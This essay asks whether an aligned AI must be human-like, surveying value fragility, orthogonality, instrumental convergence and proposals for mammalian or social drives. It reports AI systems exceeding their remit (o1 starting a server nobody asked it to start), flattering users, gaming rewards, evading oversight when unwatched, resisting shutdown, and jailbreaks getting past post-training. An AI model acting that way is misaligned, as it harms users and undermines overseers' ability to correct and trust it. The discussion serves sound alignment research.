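# Must Aligned AI Be Human-Like? The Argument and the Record of Human-Like AI Claims

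## What "human-like" and "aligned" mean, and how the two questions connect

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence's goals and conduct fit what people intend and value. Thinkers in the field have long disagreed about whether an AI can be safe for people only if its goals and drives are like human ones, or whether a safe AI could be very unlike humans. Some also think that today's language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already resemble people because they learn from what people have written.

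A related, older dispute is about claims that machines are human-like. Since the 1950s, researchers and companies have announced machines that think, talk or feel like people, and most of those announcements have not held up. Critics cite this record against each new claim, and defenders reply that past failures do not show what is possible. The two disputes meet in the argument that, because claims about human-like machines have failed, claims about aligned ones should be distrusted. Much of the trouble with this argument comes from the terms "human-like" and "aligned".

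### Five senses of "human-like"

A machine can resemble people in one respect and differ from them in every other, so "human-like" means little until someone names the respect. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the representations and processes it uses, and the physical material that implements them. A machine could match people at any one of these levels and not at the others. Marr's scheme leaves out a system's goals and whether it feels anything. Both come up constantly in arguments about alignment, so it helps to add them to Marr's three levels and work with five senses of "human-like".

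Human-like *behaviour* means giving the answers people give, including their mistakes and disagreements. Ying and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how supportive the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is. The ratings averaged 69.4 and varied widely. A system that behaved like the participants would reproduce that spread, whereas an ordinary classifier gives a single answer. A model has human-like *internal concepts* to the extent that it represents as similar the things people consider similar, for example by placing a penguin nearer to a sparrow than to a chessboard. Researchers call the closeness of this match representational alignment.

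A human-like *way of thinking* concerns the steps between question and answer. For example, a schoolchild and a pocket calculator both find that 347 × 28 is 9,716, but only the child does it by carrying digits. A household robot would have human-like *motives* if, say, it grew attached to the family it served and valued their company for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) imagines an AI that clearly lacks such motives because its only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

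Human-like *experience* is the hardest to establish. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, write in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that AI assistants such as the company's Claude often appear to express frustration when a task goes badly, although nobody explicitly trained them to. This is human-like behaviour, but it is human-like experience only if the system feels frustrated, and we cannot tell from its words whether it does.

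A model can fit one of these senses without fitting another. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith recalls the old worry about a genie that knows exactly what its master means but does not care. Similarly, a model could have our concept of honesty without being inclined to be honest.

People also confuse human-like with *human-level*, which means as good as people at a task, whatever the method. The calculator is far above human level at multiplication. Ying and colleagues show how far the two can diverge even on tasks that look like tests of human understanding. They took 30 items from each of nine AI benchmarks, on subjects such as moral judgement, irony, dark humour and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and put them to 117 people. On average, the participants agreed with the benchmarks' official answers 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 45%, a little worse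 than a coin toss, on the benchmark that contains the remark about the quotations, which its makers had labelled "unsupportive". A program that matched every label would score about 30 points higher than the average participant, and this would make it less like the participants. The size of the gap calls for some caution, because the researchers deliberately chose subjective tasks and replaced the benchmarks' multiple-choice format with sliders, which may account for part of the disagreement.

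### What "aligned" asks of a machine

"Aligned" also has several meanings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition, on which an AI's goals, values and behaviours should be consistent with those its creators or operators intend. But scientists cannot yet say what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice much research uses a definition that covers only behaviour, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), people who use the term often disagree about what they are aligning. Some mean a system's capacity to carry out tasks, others its observable behaviour, and others the way a general-purpose agent combines its skills to pursue a goal.

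How plausible it is that alignment requires human-likeness depends on how alignment is defined. A spelling checker that behaves as intended is aligned in the thin sense, and nobody thinks it needs human motives. People who think alignment requires human-like motives have the richer definition in mind, and usually a far more powerful machine.

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, describes two different targets for such machines. A *sovereign* AI would want exactly what people would want on full reflection, so they could safely let it act without any power to correct it. A *corrigible* AI has somewhat wrong values, but it accepts correction and does not seize power. Yudkowsky thinks neither can be achieved at present. He argues that human values are too complicated to teach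 a sovereign at the first attempt, and that accepting shutdown conflicts with the reasoning of any capable agent that has a goal.

Carlsmith argues that developers should aim for something close to corrigibility, and he makes two observations that help define the terms. First, a sovereign AI with perfect values would still take over the world, though it would then do good things with it. Second, "corrigible" covers both not going rogue and accepting shutdown or changes to one's values, and an agent can have the first property without the second. Humans, for example, resist death and brainwashing without trying to exterminate everyone else. If that is right, an AI with thoroughly human motives might be a poor candidate for the second property.

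How closely an AI's motives must match ours depends a good deal on what kind of AI we are trying to build. According to the value fragility claim, very hard optimization for slightly wrong values leads to a world people would find worthless, so small errors in a sovereign AI could be ruinous.

### Drives, goals and intelligence

A *drive* is a built-in source of motivation, such as hunger, curiosity or attachment, as opposed to a goal that someone works out by reasoning. Bostrom notes that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. He raises the point because the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had written of "basic drives" in advanced AI. The phrase suggests an inner urge like those people feel, but Omohundro meant only tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them.

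Most arguments about what an AI's goals will be draw on two theses from Bostrom. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a machine whose final goal is to count grains of sand could be brilliant. The thesis is only about what is possible, and some combinations may be easier to build than others. Bostrom guessed that simple goals such as counting sand would be easier to give a machine than human values.

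One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and act on it. Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a machine could know what morality requires without being moved by it. It might write excellent ethics papers and go on making paperclips. He thinks refuting the thesis would require showing that certain abilities cannot be had or learned without certain final goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) comes closer to showing this. It argues that because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence is full of values from the start.

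This may well be true of organisms, but it would not refute Bostrom's claim about possible minds. The remaining question is what happens in the machines people actually build. Dung points to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some outputs over others. Trainers can set almost any reward and get a system that is very good at collecting it. Some game-playing programs, for example, go round in circles for points and never play the game as its designers intended. Dung leaves open the most important case, which is whether a system could become broadly competent in the real world by training on an arbitrary reward.

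The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, because those means are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom's examples are staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own reasoning and technology, and acquiring resources. An AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand has no fear of death, but it cannot count if someone switches it off. So an AI might behave much like an ambitious person, defending itself and gathering power, without having any human motives.

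Researchers disagree about how much the thesis predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but argues that we often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they confer without already knowing its goals. He thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes further, arguing that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI threatens human existence.

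### Anthropomorphic bias and anthropomorphic design

If intelligence does not bring human goals with it, anyone who expects an AI to be like a person needs a reason. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) use *anthropomorphic bias* to mean the default assumption that an arbitrary AI will have things in common with human beings. They note that this usually comes with an assumption of malice, as in films where machines set out to enslave humanity. In their own example of what could go wrong, a domestic robot with no malice correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious, does not understand what the animal means to the family, and cooks it.

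*Anthropomorphic design* is the deliberate construction of an AI that shares important features of the human mind. Sarma and Hay think that solving alignment may call for this, and perhaps even require it. They propose starting from what humans share with other mammals, including attachment, anger, playfulness, anxiety and love, and letting the AI refine this rough starting point by observing people. The more recent *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* takes a similar approach, reasoning that if humans can do things that lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like machines probably can too. It adds that nobody yet knows what code would produce good motives.

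Someone can consistently condemn the bias of assuming without evidence that AI is human-like and recommend building human-like AI. They can believe that AI will be nothing like us unless engineers make it so, and that engineers should make it so. Believing, on evidence, that some existing AI is human-like is not bias either. For language models, the evidence people cite begins with how developers make them.

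### How developers make a language model

The work has two main stages. In *pre-training*, developers run a huge amount of text through a neural network and adjust the strength of its connections until it predicts well what comes next in a document. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, whether a recipe, a speech or a forum argument. Marks and colleagues stress that to continue a story well, a model has to represent what the characters believe and want.

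In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant so that its replies come closer to the ones they prefer. They may give it examples to imitate, or reward replies that human judges favour or answers that a program verifies as correct, as in mathematics. According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, this second stage selects and refines one of the many characters that the network learned to simulate in the first.

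Training a model on human preferences need not make it more like a human, as Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* Suppose that 70 people in 100 would answer a question curtly and 30 thoroughly, and that readers prefer the thorough answers. A model that reproduces the human mixture will be curt 70% of the time, and training it on the readers' preferences will make it curt less often. More generally, Yuan and colleagues prove that if a model already matches the way people respond, training it on any preference among those responses will make it stop matching.

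They also trained two families of models on answers written by people, weighting some answers more than others. The stronger the weighting, the lower the probability the models assigned to new human answers, whether the weights favoured answers people liked or ones they disliked. The experiment concerns human-likeness in written replies and does not show whether the models' concepts or motives became more or less human.

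### The argument that joins the two disputes

With the terms in hand, the argument that links alignment to the record of human-like machines is short:

1. An aligned AI must be human-like.
2. Claims to have built a human-like AI have always failed.
3. So claims to have built an aligned AI deserve disbelief.

If the first premise is true, anyone who claims to have built an aligned AI is also claiming to have built a human-like one, even if they do not say so. The second premise is that claims of human-like AI have a poor record. Together, the premises give a reason to doubt claims of aligned AI, but they do not imply that aligned AI is impossible.

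The argument works only if "human-like" means the same thing in both premises. People who defend the first premise are generally talking about motives. They think a machine without something like human care will sooner or later do something terrible. Many of the claims in the historical record were instead about behaviour or thinking, such as a program that conversed or reasoned like a person. Nothing follows about aligned AI from "an aligned AI must have human-like motives" and "no program has conversed like a person", because a program might converse well or badly whatever its motives.

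A defender of the argument can repair it by restricting the record to claims about human-like motives, then showing that enough of these claims have failed to support a generalization. Alternatively, they can add a premise that connects the senses of "human-like", for instance that nothing could have human-like motives without also thinking in a human-like way. Neither repair is easy, and the second depends on a substantial theory of mind.

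The meaning of "aligned" can also shift. The first premise is most plausible for a sovereign AI, to which people would hand over the future. A developer who calls a chatbot aligned may mean only that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Rejecting the claim that an AI is aligned in the first sense does not automatically justify rejecting the claim that it is aligned in the second.

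If the terms keep the same meanings throughout, a critic can deny that aligned AI must be human-like, most directly by describing a machine with strange motives that still reliably does as people ask and does not seek power. A critic can also deny that claims of human-like AI have always failed. A single claim that held up, in the argument's sense of "human-like", would refute the premise as it stands, although a defender could weaken the premise to "nearly always" and keep most of the argument's force.

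A critic can instead accept both premises and dispute the inference. Past failures count against a new claim only if it belongs in the same *reference class* as the old ones. Forecasters use this term for the group of past cases they use to judge a new one. Someone who thinks language models differ in kind from the programs of the 1960s will want a different class. The sceptic answers that people who made the earlier claims could also say their machines were new.

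## The case that alignment requires human-like goals and drives

People give two main arguments that an aligned AI must be human-like. The argument from goals is that a sufficiently powerful AI will reshape the world to suit its values, so it had better share human values in detail. The argument from drives is that an AI will reliably care about people only if its makers build that care in as a basic drive, much as evolution made mammals care for their young. Accepting one argument doesn't require accepting the other. Yudkowsky, who did most to develop the argument from goals, thinks a handful of human-like drives would do us very little good.

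### Value fragility

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has inherited human morals reliably and in detail. That inheritance must include metamorals, his term for the standards people use to criticize and improve their morals, so moral opinions could still change.

Yudkowsky says he would be delighted with a galaxy full of strange beings pursuing goals we would never understand, so his argument is less parochial than it may sound. He argues that when we picture such a galaxy, we assume without noticing that it contains things people value, such as conscious beings who enjoy their lives, make discoveries and do not repeat one day forever. Those things will not appear unless something that values them brings them about, and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would not do so.

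Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with almost every human value except our dislike of repetition would work out the best experience it can have and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued the feelings people enjoy, but did not care whether they correspond to anything, would feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. He also describes the reverse, a mind that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody is there to enjoy them, although he admits he does not know whether such a mind is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, not that this is true of every value.

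Whether Yudkowsky is right depends partly on how the different parts of value combine. If the worth of a future were the sum of a hundred goods, a mind that did not value one of them might produce a future 99% as good. His examples suggest something more like multiplication, where a single zero makes the whole product zero. A wonderful day, for instance, loses most of its value on its trillionth repetition, however much love and beauty it contains. But the result could be disastrous even if values simply add up. A mind that is trying as hard as it can to get what it wants will devote no resources to a good it does not value if it could use them for something it does, so every good missing from its values disappears entirely.

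One objection is that a superintelligence would notice that its values were defective and correct them. But it could judge them only by the standard it started with. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, give an example in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. An AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes considers changing itself so that it can feel happy. It correctly predicts that its happy future self would never want to change back, but also that this self would make fewer cubes, so it declines. For the same sort of reason, a person would refuse a pill that would make them obsessed with titanium cubes, even knowing that they would be glad of it afterwards.

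Another objection is that boredom must be universal because it is useful. Creatures that never try anything new fail to learn, so any intelligent mind should dislike repetition. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind can get the benefits of exploring without feeling bored, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a machine has 1,000 turns and two levers. The first lever always gives 5 points. The second gives either 0 every time or 10 every time, with even odds, and only trying it reveals which. If the machine never tries the second lever, it earns 5,000 points. If it tries the second lever once and then sticks with the better one, it earns on average 5 points on the first turn and 7.5 on each of the other 999, or about 7,500. A machine built only to maximize points will therefore explore. But if the second lever gives 10, the machine will pull it on all 999 remaining turns, because repetition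 doesn't lower its score.

Their own version is an AI that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It might use up one galaxy over a million years trying every plausible recipe once, then turn all the others into the best cheesecake it found and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, and it would not care. They do not expect a real AI to want cheesecake. The example shows that curiosity and boredom are one way of gathering information, which evolution happened to find in animals, and that other minds might use another.

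The 2009 essay states its conclusion more than it argues for it. Yudkowsky says in the essay that a full defence would draw on three-quarters of his posts on the blog he then wrote for. The supplement fills in some of the missing steps, but neither text measures how much harm a given error in values would do, and the boredom example alone cannot show that most errors would be ruinous.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect alien drives

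*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reaches the same conclusion by a different route. Yudkowsky and Soares no longer suggest that engineers might get everything right except boredom. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement, they call that outcome implausible, because engineers skilled enough to instil every value but one would almost surely be skilled enough to stop the AI before they had finished. They expect the drives of a real superintelligence to be much further from ours. On the book's website, *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a page about the fictional AI in the book's second part, lays out the sequence of its central chapters. Together with the claims about how developers make AI and who would win a conflict, the argument is:

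1. Developers grow AIs by a training process they do not understand, rather than designing them part by part.
2. As AIs become more intelligent, they increasingly take the initiative and pursue ends of their own.
3. Those ends will be strange, and at least slightly different from what anyone intended.
4. Small differences are enough for an AI to prefer a world without us, if it can get one.
5. A superintelligence could get one.
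6. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone dies.

The first premise is the least contentious. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that nobody can look at the billions of numbers that training produces and predict how the system will behave in a wide range of conditions. For the second premise, Yudkowsky and Soares point to signs of persistence in existing models. OpenAI's o1 was given the task of retrieving files by breaking into computer systems, but the programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found an open port, started the server itself and finished the job, although nobody had trained or asked it to start the server. This shows resourcefulness in pursuing a goal someone else had set, but it doesn't show that the model has goals of its own.

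Most of the argument for alien drives concerns the third premise. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that hoarding nuts helps a squirrel live until spring and breed, but the squirrel does not hoard in order to breed. Planning of that kind takes a brain with concepts of winter, food and mating, and squirrels needed to survive the winter long before they could have evolved one. An instinct to hoard was much easier for evolution to find. Similarly, our ancestors benefited from energy-rich food, and a liking for sweetness was a good enough guide to it. Now we can satisfy that liking with things that have no nutritional value, such as the sweetener sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if AI training also picks up whatever mechanism is easiest to find, it will produce drives that match the trainers' intentions only in conditions like those of training.

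They think this has already happened with flattery. Developers wanted assistants that help people, but training often rewarded replies that pleased users, and the data did not clearly separate helping from pleasing. The result looks to them more like an impulse to flatter than an intention to help, and it can seriously harm users at risk of psychosis.

Good behaviour in training is also compatible with many different motives. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* gives the example of a robot trained to paint a barn red. The robot may end up liking red barns, bright colours, smooth arm movements or the owner's approving looks, and most likely some mixture of these. Any of these motives would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a robot that no longer needed the owner or the barn. *AGI Ruin* gives a general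 reason to expect this problem with values in particular. False beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which training corrects. But if an AI has the wrong values and still behaves well in every training example, training has nothing to correct.

The fourth premise does not require malice. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still destroy their forests to use the land for something else. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that flourishing people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so an AI will leave room for them only if it specifically wants flourishing people.

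An AI with millions of preferences might care a little about free people getting what they want and devote a billionth of the universe to it, which would still be a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would benefit. They argue that this preference would interact with all the others and could be satisfied in many ways that nobody would enjoy. The AI might hold humanity forever to the values of the 2020s, decide that all life forms count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals, or grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. These are illustrations, not predictions, and they show only that bad forms of caring are easy to imagine. Yudkowsky and Soares would need a further argument to show that bad forms are likelier than good ones in an AI that had learned about caring from people.

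The fifth premise rests on an analogy with chess. We can be confident that the chess program Stockfish will beat any human, even though we don't know which moves it will play. AIs can also copy themselves instantly, think faster than people and work without rest.

### Objections to the argument from goals

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review published the day the book came out, that its reasoning proves far too much, because it applies to any descendants who change under selection or training. Our great-great-grandchildren will want things we cannot predict, and they will outnumber us. If that were enough to conclude that they will kill everyone unlike them and live joyless lives, we should be trying to prevent them from existing. Some people object that AIs will change faster than human descendants, or that human desires are less malleable.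 Hanson answers that culture also changes human values quickly and makes people quite pliable.

A reply beneath Hanson's review draws an analogy with car engines. Most ways of putting iron together do not make an engine, yet a competent engineer can improve an engine's design, but random changes will ruin it. On this view, human descendants differ from AIs because parents who value love and joy deliberately raise children who value them too, and AI developers do not know how to do the equivalent. This answers Hanson's objection only if the changes made by training are close to random with respect to human values, which is the point in dispute.

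Hanson also doubts that an AI's earlier training tells us nothing about what it will want later, and that people can influence AI only early on. The doubt about timing seems to me the most damaging, because the argument works only if people lose the power to correct an AI before they have noticed and fixed the errors that matter.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* objects to the comparison with natural selection and argues that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding. Breeders choose which animals to keep with a result in mind, and dogs are much friendlier to people than wolves are. The analogy makes a human-friendly outcome look more achievable, but breeders have also produced dogs with traits that no one wanted, and they have never bred animals smarter than themselves.

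### An AI that people could leave in charge

The same premises imply that only an AI with human values would be safe to leave in charge. If a superintelligence will get whatever it most wants, people will flourish only if the outcome it prefers among those it can reach includes flourishing people. If value is fragile, a rough match is not enough, and the AI would have to share every part of human values whose loss would be ruinous. This is the sovereign AI that Yudkowsky describes in *AGI Ruin*.

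The conclusion holds only if we cannot build a safe AI that leaves people in charge. *AGI Ruin* compares making a highly capable AI corrigible to training a system that has learned arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. The special case may hold on the training examples, but it is likely to fail on new problems because everything else the system has learned conflicts with it. People who share this pessimism see human values as the only safe option, and Yudkowsky thinks that option cannot be achieved on the first attempt either. This is why he and Soares want development to stop. Carlsmith rejects the requirement for human values, arguing that we do not need to build AIs whose long-term goals we would be happy to see them pursue as hard as possible.

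Even Yudkowsky and Soares do not think an AI with human values would have to be like a person. They note in a footnote to the supplement that nobody needs to list every human desire and assign it a weight. In principle, an AI could have a goal that refers to people, such as helping them do what they are trying to do, or what they would try to do if they were wiser and knew more. Such an AI might never feel bored, but it would leave room for novelty because people want it. They think this could be done one day, but call it a pipe dream for AIs that developers grow in a hurry. The argument from goals therefore requires that an AI's motives lead it to want what is good for us, but not that it have human emotions, experience or ways of thinking.

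### Mammalian value systems

None of this explains how human values could get into a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs without some initial seed of care for things like friendship will not grow to care about them. Proponents of the argument from drives say engineers should build in that seed, and that evolution has already produced an example of it.

Sarma and Hay propose that human values are a combination of mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural history. Mammalian values are much older and simpler than the other two components. If that is right, an engineer who wants to give an AI human-compatible values could start it with something like a mammal's emotions and let it learn the rest, including table manners and property law, from people's behaviour and from their books and films.

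Sarma and Hay start from the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp who, with Lucy Biven, identified seven emotional systems common to mammals. *Seeking* drives an animal to explore, and it also powers the other systems, as when a mother looks for food for her young. *Rage* directs the animal against a specific threat. *Fear* makes it freeze and then perhaps flee. *Lust* leads to courtship and mating, and *care* to tenderness towards loved ones, especially offspring. *Panic/grief* is the pain a young animal feels when it loses its caregiver, and it pushes animals towards one another. *Play* lets young animals bond and practise skills, often while they take turns at being dominant and submissive. Panksepp locates these systems mainly in the older regions beneath the cortex, which vary less between species than the cortex does. Sarma and Hay suggest treating the AI's intelligence as a new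 kind of cortex on top of these older systems.

Sarma and Hay suggest that an AI start from mammalian values and then learn through methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Their reason for this starting point is practical. An AI with a better first guess needs fewer examples, and so has fewer chances to do harm while it learns. It might also find agreement where people see only conflict. In their example, two friends are choosing a restaurant, and one wants Indian food and the other Italian. If the first really wants spice and the second wants noodles, they can both be happy with Thai. Sarma and Hay hope that many disputes between cultures are like this, but choosing a restaurant is an easy case, and some disputes are over things that only one side can have.

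They say that mammalian values are not the same as human values, that their breakdown is informal, and that they have left out most of the neuroscience and its controversies. They suggest testing the idea by inferring goals separately from videos of people and videos of other mammals and seeing how closely the two sets match.

The obvious problem is that the list includes rage, so an AI with all seven systems would have a capacity for anger as well as tenderness. Sarma and Hay's formula, "mammalian values merged with AI cognition," does not specify which systems to leave out. Mammals also direct care mostly at their own young, and a wolf that cares for her pups still kills deer. People sometimes extend care much further, and Sarma and Hay cite our fondness for pets and for videos of unlikely animal friendships. But in their own terms, much of what leads a family to treat dogs as companions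 and pigs as food comes from culture, which an AI with a mammalian core would still have to learn.

### Social instincts without the cruel ones

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has worked out in more detail which drives to copy and which to omit. His proposal treats the brain as two interacting systems, a view described in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. A learning subsystem acquires knowledge and skills during an animal's lifetime, much as an artificial neural network does. A steering subsystem, which is mostly fixed at birth, supplies the goals and reward signals that direct the learning. The code of an AI built this way would have a corresponding place for a *reward function*, the rule that determines what counts as good for the AI, and programmers could put any rule there.

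In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes four human social rewards. *Sympathy reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. *Approval reward* is the same mechanism when the friend is thinking about you, and it makes people want others to like and respect them. The other two are the reverse of these and apply to enemies. *Schadenfreude reward* makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and *provocation reward* makes it pleasant to pick fights. Byrnes thinks programmers can and should leave out the last two. Byrnes also thinks they should not copy human nature wholesale, since nobody wants an AI with bloodlust, teenage angst or a craving for status.

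This is the best answer to the complaint that human drives include revenge, because it treats cruelty as something that can be left out. But leaving it out may also remove drives we want to keep. Byrnes himself has raised the possibility that our sense of fairness grows out of the same reactions as jealousy, in which case an AI incapable of jealousy might not care about fairness either.

Removing an AI's cruel drives does not make its kind ones safe. Byrnes thinks an AI with sympathy reward alone would be a "ruthless sociopath" that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible and might strap them all to tables on heroin drips. Approval reward is supposed to counteract this. In people, it leads to pride, a self-image they want to live up to, and respect for what others want for themselves. For example, an honest person usually avoids lying because they do not want to be a liar, not because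 they have calculated the consequences of each lie.

Byrnes worries most about whether this pride would survive in a superintelligence, and he presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that even scrupulous people are honest partly because they can imagine being caught. Something vastly cleverer than everyone around it wouldn't worry about that, and if it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it. The optimist answers that people also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, who won't catch them, and that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. The pessimist doubts that the pride would last without at least occasional real contact with people who could disapprove. I find the pessimist more persuasive, since even the most powerful rulers have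 depended on other people in ways that a superintelligence might not.

An AI might also be wrong about who deserves sympathy. Most people feel nothing for bacteria, and an AI might feel nothing for us. It could also make the opposite mistake and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. In humans, innate cues such as faces, voices and touch help determine who receives sympathy, and it is not clear what would do this for a machine that developed without a body.

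Byrnes acknowledges that he has published only a sketch of how the reward mechanism might work in the human brain, and that the matching code is still an unsolved problem. He is planning for a scenario in which several groups can build powerful brain-like AI within a year or two of one another, and he expects that it would probably end in human extinction. He tentatively recommends building a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" AI rather than one that loves us. This AI would have the human-like but fairly unusual drive of taking pride in working out what is true and telling people, and it would then help decide what to do next.

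### Bounded alignment

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues for human-like AI for a different reason, which is that people will not understand machines that are too unlike them. We can guess why a bird flies off as we approach, because we also run from danger. A generally intelligent machine would not share our biology, family ties or lifespan, and might be able to copy and modify its own mind. Minai says the thoughts and values of such "alien intelligences" could be incomprehensible to us. Minai agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on this point, but concludes that engineers should make the machines less alien.

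Minai argues that a useful general agent, even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant, needs autonomy, imagination, its own motivation and the ability to keep learning. These same abilities let it deceive, disobey and do harm, and continued learning may erode any good behaviour its makers built in. Minai concludes that perfect alignment is impossible in principle for such an agent, and that the most anyone can achieve is *bounded alignment*, in which the agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. The term is modelled on "bounded rationality", the idea that real decision-makers settle for options that are good enough.

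In Minai's view, current methods fall short of even this because they leave good behaviour to post-training, when the model is already powerful. Minai compares this to civilizing an adult raised by wolves, except that the model already knows a vast amount. Post-training produces a veneer of good behaviour, which users can get through with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to evade a model's restrictions.

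Minai proposes that developers teach AI agents values from the beginning and in stages, as parents do with children. An infant learns simple rules that continue to constrain it as its abilities grow, and people house-train a puppy while its choices are still simple. The aim is for the agent to find violating its values intolerable. Agents would also have innate features that make them easier to align, since upbringing alone would probably not be enough, as attempts to raise wolves and chimpanzees at home have shown. Agents and people would be similar enough to understand each other's minds.

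Minai discusses a detailed study by Mineault and colleagues of how *NeuroAI*, which applies neuroscience to AI, could make AI safer. The study covers methods such as building digital twins of animals and humans with simulated bodies, training large general-purpose models of the brain, and fine-tuning AI systems on brain recordings. Minai finds these theoretically compelling but too ambitious at present. Some are becoming feasible for the fruit fly, but scaling them up to rodents, let alone people, would be prohibitively difficult. Minai therefore proposes borrowing the general organization of animal minds, including how they evolve and develop, without trying to reproduce a brain in detail.

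Copying animals brings back the problem of bad drives, and Minai does not think engineers can leave all of them out. In Minai's view, an agent with no drive for self-preservation could not cope in a dangerous and changing world, so self-preservation is among the most basic drives of any general intelligence, and it gives rise to others, such as risk avoidance and the pursuit of dominance. Byrnes, by contrast, hopes to choose which drives to include. This disagreement may matter less for self-preservation, because instrumental convergence, if it holds, would give most agents that tendency anyway. It would matter more for an urge to dominate, since that could lead an agent to seek power over people even when it did not need that power.

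Minai concedes that we should expect no better behaviour from such agents than from "well-behaved humans and trained animals." Their alignment could fail under stress or bad influence, as it does in people. If they became much more intelligent than we are, we might have no more say over their attitudes than chimpanzees have over ours.

That is a large concession, given how many agents Minai expects. If a billion agents each did something unacceptable on just one day in a million, there would be about a thousand such incidents a day. People tolerate this failure rate in one another because no single person can do unlimited damage and others can usually step in. The same rate would not be reassuring in an agent that nobody could stop. According to the argument from goals, an AI left in charge needs nearly perfect values, and Minai argues that perfect alignment cannot be achieved. Anyone who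 accepts both claims has a reason never to leave an AI in charge.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has made the best-known version of the argument from drives. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that trying to keep AI submissive would not work, because systems much smarter than people would find ways around any restriction. He also said that an intelligent agent would soon acquire subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, so he proposed that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts. He argued that a superintelligent mother would not want to remove that instinct, because she would not want her children to die. Hinton was still making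 the proposal in 2026.

The last step of his reasoning is sound but limited. As in the titanium cube example, the agent protects the goal it already has, and an agent that really cares about people will see that ceasing to care would be bad for them. But an AI that protects its goals will protect a defective form of care just as firmly, so it is very important to get the first version of the instinct right.

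The comparison itself is shakier. A human mother is only partly under her baby's control. She responds to its cries, but she also decides what it eats, where it goes and when it sleeps. Babies also grow up, and mothers generally want them to. The bond has a biological basis that computers lack. Sarma and Hay associate the care system with the hypothalamus and the hormone oxytocin, and Minai expects artificial agents to have nothing like animal kinship ties. This objection would be decisive if care required those chemicals, but Byrnes would answer that care depends on the reward signal they help to carry, and that code can carry a reward signal too. Such a signal may be enough for caring behaviour, even if it leaves open whether the machine would feel anything.

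The lack of a mechanism is a harder problem. Hinton acknowledged that he did not know how to do it technically, and there is little to build on beyond some early experiments in training models towards empathy. *AGI Ruin* explains that training acts on what a system does, and that there is no general method for giving it a particular motive or checking that the motive is there. A system that had learned to act like a devoted mother only while people were watching would pass the same tests as one that was devoted.

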